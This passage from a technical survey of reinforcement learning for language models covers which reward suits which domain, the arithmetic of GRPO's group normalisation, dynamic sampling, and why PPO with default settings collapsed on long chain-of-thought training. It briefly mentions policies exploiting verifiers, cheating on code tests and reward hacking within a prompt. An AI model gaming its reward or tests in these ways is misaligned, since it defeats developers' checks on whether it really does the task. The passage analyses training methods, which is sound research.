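| Maths with short answers | Answer matching, with a verifier for rejected answers if there is enough computing power | Verifiers added about 1 to 2 points in matched runs by Aggarwal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues |
| Maths with complicated answers | A strong model-based verifier | Large gain in matched runs by Aggarwal and colleagues, where a weak verifier did harm |
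| Science with short free-form answers | Answer matching and a verifier | Gains of up to 3.6 points in Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, but one verifier was exploited |
| Code | Tests, with a separate defence against cheating | DeepSeek's practice, and one puzzle task in *Right in the Right Way* |
| Medical advice | Rubrics with a strong judge, plus checks of overall quality | Gains in Gunjal and colleagues, but lower overall quality in Mahmoud and colleagues |
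| Legal reasoning | A learned reward model that also scores the argument | One comparison, *LexReward*, on criteria similar to the reward's |
| Creative writing | A learned reward model, scalar or generative | One small policy in Aggarwal and colleagues, graded by a language model |
| General chat | Learned reward models, for a limited number of steps | Scores before and after a mixed stage in *DeepSeek-R1*, without a matched run |
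| Proofs | A proof checker for formal proofs, and a capable judge for prose | No matched comparison in these studies |

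## What does group normalisation do with pass-or-fail rewards and with graded scores?

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards in a group differ at all, the resulting advantages average zero and have a standard deviation of one, however large or small the differences were. With pass-or-fail rewards, this shifts some weight between questions of different difficulty. With graded scores, such as those from a learned reward model, a difference of a hundredth of a point can produce as large an update as a much bigger difference would.

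### Advantages for pass-or-fail rewards

Let $p$ be the share of correct responses in a group. If a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is $p$. A correct response is $1-p$ above the average and a wrong one is $p$ below it, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Dividing each distance by the square root of the variance gives the advantages that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives:

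$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

In a group of eight, they take these values:

| Correct responses | $p$ | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Right, without the division | Wrong, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
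| 4 of 8 | 1/2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 7/8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. Mroueh concludes that GRPO mainly reinforces successes on hard questions and mainly penalizes failures on easy ones. This is true of individual responses, but the positive and negative advantages cancel across the group. In the first row, the one correct response has an advantage of +2.65, and the advantages of the seven wrong ones add up to −2.65.

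Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much each group contributes to training. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and response length, let $\bar{s}_{+}$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses, and $\bar{s}_{-}$ the average over the wrong ones. The group's update is then

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\;\bar{s}_{+} - (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\bar{s}_{-} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-})$$

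The difference in brackets is the direction from wrong responses towards correct ones. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, which is 0.50 for an evenly split group and 0.33 for a group with one or seven correct responses out of eight. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the factor would be $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 and 0.11. Evenly split groups have the most influence either way, but their factor is 1.5 times as large as the other groups' with the division, compared with 2.3 times without it.

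### Groups with no signal

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, the formula would divide zero by zero. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage zero, so the group has no effect on the policy.

If $p$ is now the policy's true success rate on a question, the probability that a group of $G$ responses gives no signal is

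$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a group of eight, the chance of no signal is 0.8% at a success rate of one half, 34% at one in eight, and 92% at one in a hundred. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with success rates measured over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. On average, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems in either all 64 attempts or none.

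*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, points out that the number of questions the policy always gets right grows during training. Fewer questions in each batch then contribute to the update, which makes it noisier. DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which generates responses to extra questions, discards every group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and continues until the batch is full. If 44% of groups give no signal, filling a batch with 32 useful groups requires generating about 57.

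Another version keeps sampling the same question until it has at least one right and one wrong response. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ responses on average. That is 3 responses at a success rate of one half, about 8 at one in eight, and 100 at one in a hundred.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether dynamic sampling is worth the extra sampling it requires. *DAPO* reports that training with it reached the same performance faster, and according to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), it contributed more to DAPO's lead over GRPO than any of the method's three other changes. But Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, tested them on general reasoning, and got the best results from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off.

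Dynamic sampling also changes which questions the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter mostly removes very hard and very easy questions, which concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. The discarded groups would have had no effect anyway, but groups from other questions replace them in the batch. *Reinforce-Ada* instead generates more responses to hard questions, so the policy is more likely to find a correct one.

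*Learning from Hard Prompts* makes a different objection. At a success rate of one in eight, a wrong response has a 39% chance of being grouped with seven other wrong ones. Discarding those groups makes the average advantage of the remaining wrong responses 1.65 times as large, while that of correct responses hardly changes. The paper infers that on hard questions the policy learns to avoid wrong responses more than to repeat correct ones. However, the advantages in each remaining group still sum to zero, so filtering doesn't change the balance between correct and wrong responses within a group.

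### Does the division favour the wrong questions?

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also doesn't divide by response length, because doing so causes a separate bias.

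The extra weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It equals 2 at a success rate of one half, 3.0 at one in eight or seven in eight, and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Calling this too much requires a standard of comparison, and for Liu and colleagues the standard is the average success rate, which training without the division tries to raise. Bay and Yearick explain that with the division and very large groups, training instead raises the average of

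$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

By this measure, raising the success rate on one question from 1% to 11% is worth 2.4 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55% on another. Both measures reach their maximum when the policy solves every question, so the choice between them affects which questions it learns first and which it leaves unsolved when it can't learn them all.

The effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the group size. On Big-Math, if the groups were very large, questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%, because all eight answers to these questions often got the same reward and so gave no signal.

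Dividing by the standard deviation may help a policy learn hard questions. In the same simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of questions rose to 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But the simulation used a separate adjustable number for each question instead of a language model, so learning one question could not affect another. The gap may also come partly from step size, because the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and dividing by it makes every update at least twice as large.

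Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division helps because it adapts the step size to each question. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the gradient for a question changes more slowly when the variance $p(1-p)$ is small, so a larger step is safe. Their main result assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and questions that do not interfere with one another. In their experiments on grade-school and competition maths, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with GRPO's division than with no division or with one divisor for all questions, but the differences disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

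Other experiments have also found that dividing by the standard deviation has little effect. *Magistral* (2025), a report by the French company Mistral on its reasoning model, compared dividing within each group, dividing within each minibatch and not dividing. It found no significant difference in test results or in the growth of response length. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters scored 52.6% on GSM8K after standard training, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the divisions by length and standard deviation. The average gain was smaller than the difference between those two runs. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, so their results cannot show the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone.

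With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation should have only a small effect. In groups of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation ranges from 0.33 to 0.50. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that it cannot fall below 0.24 in mixed groups of up to 16, so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of about two at most. With graded scores, the standard deviation has no such lower limit.

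### Tiny differences between graded scores

The table below shows two groups of scores from a reward model. The last row gives each score minus its group's average, divided by the standard deviation of all eight scores.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.70, 0.71, 0.71, 0.72 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0071 | 0.71 |
| GRPO's advantages | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
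| Without the division | −0.01, 0, 0, +0.01 | −1, 0, 0, +1 |
| One divisor for both groups | −0.02, 0, 0, +0.02 | −2, 0, 0, +2 |

GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, although the reward model scored the better response 2 points higher in one group and only 0.02 points higher in the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would prefer the better response 88% of the time with a 2-point lead and 50.5% of the time with a 0.02-point lead.

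A reward model almost never gives two different responses the same score. Even if eight responses are equally good, its errors make their scores differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges these differences until they have the same spread as in any other group. An answer matcher would give all eight the same reward, and the policy would not change. Random errors cancel over many groups and only make training noisier. But if the reward model slightly prefers longer responses, for example, then on prompts where the responses are equally good, GRPO reinforces length as strongly as it would reinforce a real difference in quality.

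*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training agents, proves that for a given amount of noise in the rewards, the error in the estimated gradient is at least a constant divided by the variance of a prompt's rewards. Halving the standard deviation quadruples this lower bound. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other −1, whether they differ by a hundredth of a point or by ten points.

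*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports this problem in training models to recommend items. The reward for an item was the share of up to 40 people who had named it. If one recommendation in a group matches a single person's choice and the rest match nobody's, it gets the same advantage as it would if it matched all 40 people's choices. A run with Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally once the developers also controlled its output length, and at that model size dividing within each group improved the results. The paper therefore treats the amplification as a worst case.

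Wei and colleagues found similarly mixed results in simulated control tasks with graded rewards. In a pendulum task with 25 actions per attempt, the standard deviations of high-spread groups grew to more than 600 times those of low-spread groups, and GRPO fell behind a version that did not divide by the standard deviation. In a task with a simulated running animal, the ratio stayed at around three and the division made almost no difference. In a pendulum task with only five actions, the ratio reached 300,000 without doing any harm, probably because the policy needed very little data to learn this task.

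There is less direct evidence for learned judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used a language model to score responses to open-ended requests. Removing the division made the reward rise faster and reach a higher peak. However, this was a diagnostic run with one policy and one judge, and a higher reward from the judge does not prove the responses were better.

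The division can also train the model in the wrong direction when the scores contain no errors. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, using scores that are highest on average when the forecaster states the true probability. With the division, the model's stated probabilities became increasingly unreliable, mostly because they were too extreme. Its top choice was correct about as often as it was without the division.

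For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group say 78% and half say 82%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 82% forecast scores better by 0.016 when the event happens and worse by 0.064 when it doesn't. The event happens four times as often as not, so these effects cancel and training doesn't push the policy away from 80% on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the higher forecast's advantage to +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Since the event happens four times out of five, training keeps pushing the forecast upwards.

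### Scores that shift from prompt to prompt

Group normalisation also subtracts the group average, which suits learned reward models well. These models' scores have no natural zero, and because preference training compares only responses to the same prompt, the zero point can shift between prompts. A reward model might score two poems 0 and 1 and two programs 3 and 4, but that wouldn't mean the programs are better. If an algorithm subtracted 2, the average of all four scores, the better poem would get −1 and the worse program +1. These errors cancel over many samples, as with any baseline that depends only on the prompt, but they add noise. Subtracting each group's average removes the shift exactly, so the better response in each pair gets +0.5.

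The Bradley-Terry formula gives meaning to the scale of the reward model's scores, but not to their average level for a prompt. GRPO subtracts the average, which removes an arbitrary part of the score, but it also divides by the standard deviation, which removes information about how confident the reward model is. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, also subtracts an average for each prompt, but it keeps that information because it doesn't divide.

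PPO can also remove the shift, but it has to learn it. The value model reads the prompt, so it can predict that responses to one prompt tend to score around 0.5 and responses to another around 3.5. Any error in that prediction stays in the advantage. Many PPO programs then normalise the advantages across the whole batch:

$$A_t^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_t - \text{mean}(A_{\text{batch}})}{\text{std}(A_{\text{batch}})}$$

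All prompts share one divisor, so large differences stay large compared with small ones. In the earlier table, the group with scores around 0.71 would have a hundredth of the other group's influence. *Magistral* used one divisor per minibatch in all its experiments to avoid giving easy and hard questions extra weight. For learned rewards, combining the group average with a shared divisor keeps the benefit of GRPO's baseline and avoids most of the amplified noise.

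Dividing by the batch's standard deviation does not remove differences in score level between prompts if the method also subtracts the batch average from raw scores. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, gives this calculation and cites REINFORCE++ as a method that normalises across the batch. The argument for that method is that optimising too much within a single prompt can lead to reward hacking, especially when the responses are similar.

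### Partial credit for a search agent

Graded scores also have an advantage over pass-or-fail rewards, because wrong responses can receive different scores. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested this with GRPO, including its division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training question required two to four linked facts.

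One reward was 1 for an exact match with a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for shared words, using a measure called token F1. If $P$ is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Sklodowska Curie" scores 0 for exact match but 0.8 for word overlap. A third reward added a minimum of 0.1 for answers in the right format. Jayadas and colleagues trained three models with each reward, using a different random seed for each. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over seven sets of test questions, for the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

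| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Word overlap | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Word overlap with a minimum for format | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

Training on exact match gave the worst result at all three seeds, even though the test also measured exact match. If the three rewards were equally good, the probability of a reward chosen in advance coming last every time would be 3.7%, and the probability of any one of them doing so would be 11%. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints using the test questions, which may have helped some runs more than others. Slower learning may partly explain the worse results for exact match. When they continued training to step 310 at seed 44, the score for exact match rose to 31.8%, above the 30.9% for word overlap with a minimum but below the 35.2% for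 word overlap alone.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the exact-match reward left too many groups without a signal. Early in training, fewer than 5% of answers matched exactly, and each group had only five responses. If the success rate were 4.6% on every question, 79% of groups would contain no correct answer, and the share would be higher if some questions were harder than others. They did not record how many groups gave no signal, but the exact-match reward produced the smallest gradients at every seed, as expected if this explanation is right. Larger groups might also have helped, since with 16 responses per group the share with no correct answer would fall to 47%.

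Partial credit may also have taught the models to finish with an answer. On the test questions that needed several facts, the models trained on exact match ended 22.8% of attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7% for word overlap and 5.0% for word overlap with a minimum. Exact match gives a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, so it rewards finishing only when the answer is right. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the models trained on exact match were slightly more accurate than the others.

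Fixed programs computed all three rewards, so the gain came from grading the answers, not from using a learned model. Word overlap is still a crude measure of correctness. If the right answer is "Pierre Curie", "Marie Curie" earns 0.5. A reward model could give partial credit more sensibly, but group normalisation would again amplify errors in its scores.

Word overlap does not always work better than exact match as a reward. Jayadas and colleagues cite an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model in which it did better, but also a study of models with 3 billion parameters or more in which it did worse. In that study, the policy trained on word overlap stopped giving final answers, and word overlap outperformed exact match only after the researchers added a penalty.

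## Why did PPO with its usual settings fail at long reasoning?

PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF when developers began to train models on maths problems that take thousands of tokens to solve, but it failed there with the same settings. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the failure at the Chinese company ByteDance. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Soon after training started, the policy's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on AIME problems fell.

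The reward did not favour short responses, because an answer matcher computed it from the final answer alone and there was no KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that two common RLHF practices had distorted them: starting the value model as a copy of a learned reward model, and setting $\lambda$ to 0.95.

### A value model copied from a reward model

A reward model is a poor starting point for the value model because it learns only from finished responses. It tends to score an unfinished response lower the earlier the text stops, whereas a value model's prediction should be high after only a few tokens if the question is easy. Copying the reward model seemed sensible because both networks read a prompt and a response and output a number.

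Suppose a quarter of the policy's responses to a question are correct, and no token changes the chance of success. An accurate value model would predict 0.25 at every token, and the advantages would average zero. Now suppose the predictions instead rise steadily from 0.05 at the first token to 0.25 at the last. With $\lambda$ at 1, the advantage is the reward minus the prediction, so it averages 0.20 at the first token, 0.10 in the middle and zero at the end. The early tokens have positive average advantages only because the value model's predictions for them were too low.

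Yuan and colleagues measured this pattern in their run, where earlier tokens had more inflated advantages. They conclude that this led the policy to favour early tokens over later ones, which shortened its responses.

This explanation is incomplete, because a baseline that depends only on the text so far doesn't change the average update, however inaccurate it is. With $\lambda$ at 1, the low predictions would make training noisier without favouring short responses. This reasoning no longer applies when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the advantage then also relies on the value model's predictions for later tokens, which depend on what the policy writes next.

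Suppose the policy has worked out the coat's price and can continue with "Answer" or "Check". Both continuations lead to a correct answer equally often, but the value model predicts 0.20 after "Answer" and 0.12 after "Check", because the first looks closer to a finished response. "Answer" then gets the larger advantage, and over many updates the policy stops checking its work. The paper doesn't test this mechanism, but it would explain why the responses shrank.

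### How the final reward fades

The usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games. In those tasks, rewards add up over a whole episode, which makes the total noisy. A maths response gets a single reward at its last token, and each token on the way back multiplies that reward's weight by $\lambda$:

| Tokens before the end | Weight at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Weight at $\lambda = 0.99$ | Weight at $\lambda = 1$ |
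|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| 10,000 | $2 \times 10^{-223}$ | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | 1 |

A tiny weight would do little harm if the value model were accurate. When the policy writes a good step, the prediction rises and the step gets credit at once, however far away the reward is. But in ordinary PPO, $\lambda$ also determines what the value model learns from. Its training target is the advantage plus its own current prediction:

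$$V_t^{\text{target}} = A_t + V_t$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, the value model's target is the final reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward has the same tiny weight in the target as in the advantage, and the value model's own predictions supply the rest. For a token far from the end, about 95% of the target comes from predictions for the next 60 tokens, so the value model learns mostly to match its own predictions.

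The two habits made each other worse because the copied reward model started with wrong predictions for early tokens, and the low $\lambda$ kept the real rewards from correcting them. In the earlier example, if the predictions rise by 0.20 over 1,000 tokens, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 inflates an early token's advantage by about 0.004. This is still far larger than the direct effect of the final reward, which has a weight of $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at that token.

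### Pretraining the value model and separating the lambdas

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. The first was to pretrain the value model before training the policy. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the value model to predict the final rewards.

The value model's error fell in two stages during pretraining. It dropped quickly as the predictions moved into the right range, then slowly as the model, according to the paper, learned which tokens lead to success. The slower stage seems to matter, since after 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining and 30.1% with 100. Accuracy was only 25.1% with 150 steps. The paper attributes this to overfitting, but a five-point difference on such a small test could be chance.

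Their other change was to use a separate $\lambda$ for each network. The value model's targets used 1.0, so it learned from the actual rewards, while the policy's advantages kept 0.95. They argue that noisy targets do little harm to the value model because it learns their average, whereas noisy advantages push the policy in random directions.

The difference in noise can be large. Suppose the value model is accurate, the chance of success is 0.25, and the outcome becomes clearer at an even rate over 1,000 tokens. The first token's advantage then has a standard deviation of 0.43 with $\lambda$ at 1, but only 0.04 with $\lambda$ at 0.95.

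When $\lambda$ is below 1, an inaccurate value model can bias the policy gradient, because later value predictions partly replace the reward. The paper's derivation that any value function adds no additional bias holds only for the prediction $V_t$ that PPO subtracts. Separate lambdas therefore work well only if the value model is reasonably accurate, which makes pretraining it more important.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, which ByteDance had fine-tuned on a few dozen examples to write its reasoning before its answer. Training used mostly maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The context length in the table is the limit on the prompt and response together, in thousands of tokens.

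| Algorithm | Context length | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8k | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 8k | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO without separate lambdas | 8k | 29.4 | 66.7 |
| VC-PPO | 8k | 41.9 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 16k | 38.9 | 70.0 |
| VC-PPO | 16k | 48.8 | 73.3 |

According to the paper's introduction, the two changes raised PPO's score from 5.6 to 49.0. This appears to mix two context lengths, because 5.6 is PPO's score at 8k and 49.0 is close to VC-PPO's score at 16k. At 8k, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9, which is still a very large gain. VC-PPO's lead over GRPO was mostly limited to AIME. At 16k, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on GPQA against GRPO's 49.4, and 12.8 on Codeforces problems against 12.6.

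The table doesn't show what happens without value pretraining, but a later paper from the same company does. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an AIME score of 60 for its full recipe, 11 without value pretraining and 33 without separate lambdas. Without value pretraining, the policy collapsed in the same way as under ordinary PPO.

### Which lambda is best for the policy?

Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the value model's at 1.0. The AIME score was 34.3 at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and only 29.4 at 1.0. The low score at 1.0 seems to conflict with other teams' work. DeepSeek's PPO came close to GRPO only with $\lambda$ at 1.0, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used 1.0 as well.

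The conflict mostly disappears once the two networks are considered separately:

| Value model's $\lambda$ | Policy's $\lambda$ | Effect on the value model | Effect on the policy | ByteDance's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Learns mostly from its own predictions | Little noise, but large bias | 5.6, without pretraining |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Learns from the actual rewards | No bias, but much noise | 29.4 |
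| 1.0 | 0.95 | Learns from the actual rewards | Little noise and less bias | 41.3 |

Teams that used one $\lambda$ for both networks were choosing between the first two rows. Raising it to 1.0 gave the value model proper targets and stopped the value model's errors from biasing the policy's updates, and these benefits outweighed the extra noise. ByteDance's value model already had proper targets, so raising the policy's $\lambda$ to 1.0 mainly added noise.

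The run labelled as having no separate lambdas has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with the policy's $\lambda$ at 1.0, so it seems to have used 1.0 for both networks. If so, the paper has no run that combines a pretrained value model with a $\lambda$ of 0.95 for both networks, and it never measures the harm from the fading reward on its own. The full method's score of 41.9 is also closer to the score of the run with the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.99 than to that of the run at 0.95.

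The large penalty for a policy $\lambda$ of 1.0 did not reappear in a later test. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and averaged its scores on four maths tests. It scored 38.8 with $\lambda$ at 1 and 38.9 with a method from *VAPO* that adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

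With this formula, the final reward's weight at the first token is roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long response. ByteDance set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which leaves a weight of about two billionths. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set it to 1.5, which leaves a weight of about half. Both of these value-model recipes still follow ByteDance's advice to use $\lambda = 1.0$ for the value model, but they no longer use its choice of 0.95 for the policy.

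Gong and colleagues argue that the real problem is applying $\lambda$ at every token, since most tokens carry little information about whether a response will succeed. Their method applies it only at tokens that the policy had given a low probability, which often start a new step in the reasoning. If a response of 1,000 tokens has 20 such tokens, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 leaves 36% of the final reward at the first token. This method averaged 41.0 on the four tests. GRPO averaged 38.1, but its score is from step 400 instead of 600 because its training had become unstable.

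### Why it is hard to value half a solution

DeepSeek's developers raised a more basic objection to value models. The early part of a long response is a poor guide to the final reward, because the policy may later revise or contradict it.

Suppose the policy has just written "60 minus 15 is 55". If it never checks its work, the chance of a correct final answer is close to zero. If it catches 60% of such mistakes, the chance is about 0.6. The correct value therefore depends on how often the policy recovers from mistakes as well as on the text, and a value model has to keep relearning that rate as training changes it.

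Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They asked GPT-5 to predict whether a policy with 8 billion parameters would solve a problem, given part of its solution and its average success rate. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129. A much smaller model, weaker at mathematics but trained on the policy's actual results, had an error of 0.051.

Value models also have trouble with fairly short solutions. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested PPO's value models on ordinary solutions to school and competition problems. They estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the policy complete it many times and counting the successes. The value models often misjudged partial solutions and were barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps. Most steps hardly changed the chance of success, so the value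 models often had little to detect.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then removed the value model and estimated each value by averaging the rewards of freshly sampled continuations. This beat standard PPO with the other settings unchanged. Better value estimates can therefore improve training, and PPO's problem in these experiments was the value model. But sampling continuations at every step of a 10,000-token response would take a lot of compute.

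Making the value model larger may not help. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the same policy's success, ten times at each size. The errors were similar at every size and varied widely between runs. The researchers suggest that a network which outputs a number immediately can't do enough computation to judge a partial solution. This is consistent with the lack of improvement with size, but the complexity theory behind it concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't prove that maths solutions are too hard for such a network to judge.

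Their alternative is a value model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It picked the better of two possible continuations 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary value model. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with several methods and averaged the results on six maths tests. Training with the reasoning value model gave a score of 51.9, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO, but took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. VC-PPO again avoided the collapse, but its earlier ten-point lead over GRPO did not reappear.

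### The KL penalty and the length of responses

DeepSeek also argued that PPO's usual KL penalty discourages long responses, because its total grows with the length of the response. Suppose that $\beta$ and the average log-ratio per token are both 0.01. Another 1,000 tokens then add 0.1 to the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a check of that length increases the average reward after the penalty only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Training would therefore discourage a check that fixes one answer in 20, even though a person would find it useful.

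The KL penalty can't explain the collapse at ByteDance, because Yuan and colleagues had set $\beta$ to zero. It is also unlikely to cause a collapse at the very start of training, when the policy and the reference model are still identical and the log-ratio is zero. Its effect should grow as the policy moves away from the reference, so developers who keep the penalty in the reward may see responses stop getting longer even after they have fixed the value model.

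### Later tests of value models

Later studies confirm that a badly initialised value model slows training down. Several of them measure its quality by explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect predictions. At 0, the predictions are no more useful than a constant, and below 0 they are worse than a constant.

In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with PPO to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For about 150 steps, the value model's explained variance stayed low and the policy made little progress. Training only the value model for the first 200 steps made the policy learn faster and more steadily. To check that the value model was the cause, they took a well-trained value model in another game and added random noise to its predictions. The more noise they added, the worse the policy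 did.

In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maths problems. They started its value model from the policy instead of a reward model and trained it for only ten steps before the policy began to learn. The value model's explained variance was then about −3 and reached zero only at about step 30. On AIME problems, the policy was 9.9 points behind a GRPO-trained policy at step 100 but only 1.7 behind at step 500. When the policy could also run Python code, it went from 6.0 points behind to 1.4 ahead.

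A poor start therefore doesn't always ruin training, and it may not explain the whole delay. On the maths problems without tools, PPO's accuracy during training fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a value model adds little there because the group average is a good baseline. With tools, a single reward covers a plan, several pieces of code and perhaps a late mistake, so it helps more to judge each part separately. In *EVPO*, PPO similarly did much better than GRPO on three tasks with many turns, such as shopping on a simulated website, but about as well on maths.

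Pretraining the value model once at the start may not be enough, because the policy keeps changing. Hou and colleagues, whose method helped train the open model GLM-5.2, call large-scale pretraining of the value model essential, but they also update it twice for every policy update. With only one update, the score on BeyondAIME, a harder test in the style of AIME, dropped from 74.8 to 69.8.

Shen and colleagues found a weakness in ByteDance's method of pretraining the value model only on responses from the initial policy. With their 35-billion-parameter model, only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps of training. A value model trained only on the early responses could learn that very long responses almost always fail. It would then undervalue long reasoning just as the policy was getting better at it.

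They therefore pretrained the value model on responses from policies of different strengths. Its predictions were more accurate early in training, and the policy learned faster and reached a higher score. The comparison isn't exact because the two pretraining datasets also differed in size.

The value model's new output layer also caused difficulty. It had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Training software usually shrinks the whole update when the gradient is too large, so this layer's large gradient also reduced the updates to the rest of the network. Starting the layer with smaller weights reduced the early prediction error from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the limit on the gradient's size greatly reduced the number of updates that were shrunk, but the final error was about the same.

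Shen and colleagues compared their method, with these changes, to a modern version of GRPO. Their method averaged 80.5 against GRPO's 76.4 with the 35-billion-parameter model, and 87.3 against 85.1 with a 397-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain for the smaller model came from using the value model to choose training questions. Each training step took 27–40% longer than with GRPO, and they did not systematically repeat the training runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

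## Is GRPO better than PPO for rule-based rewards once both are tuned?

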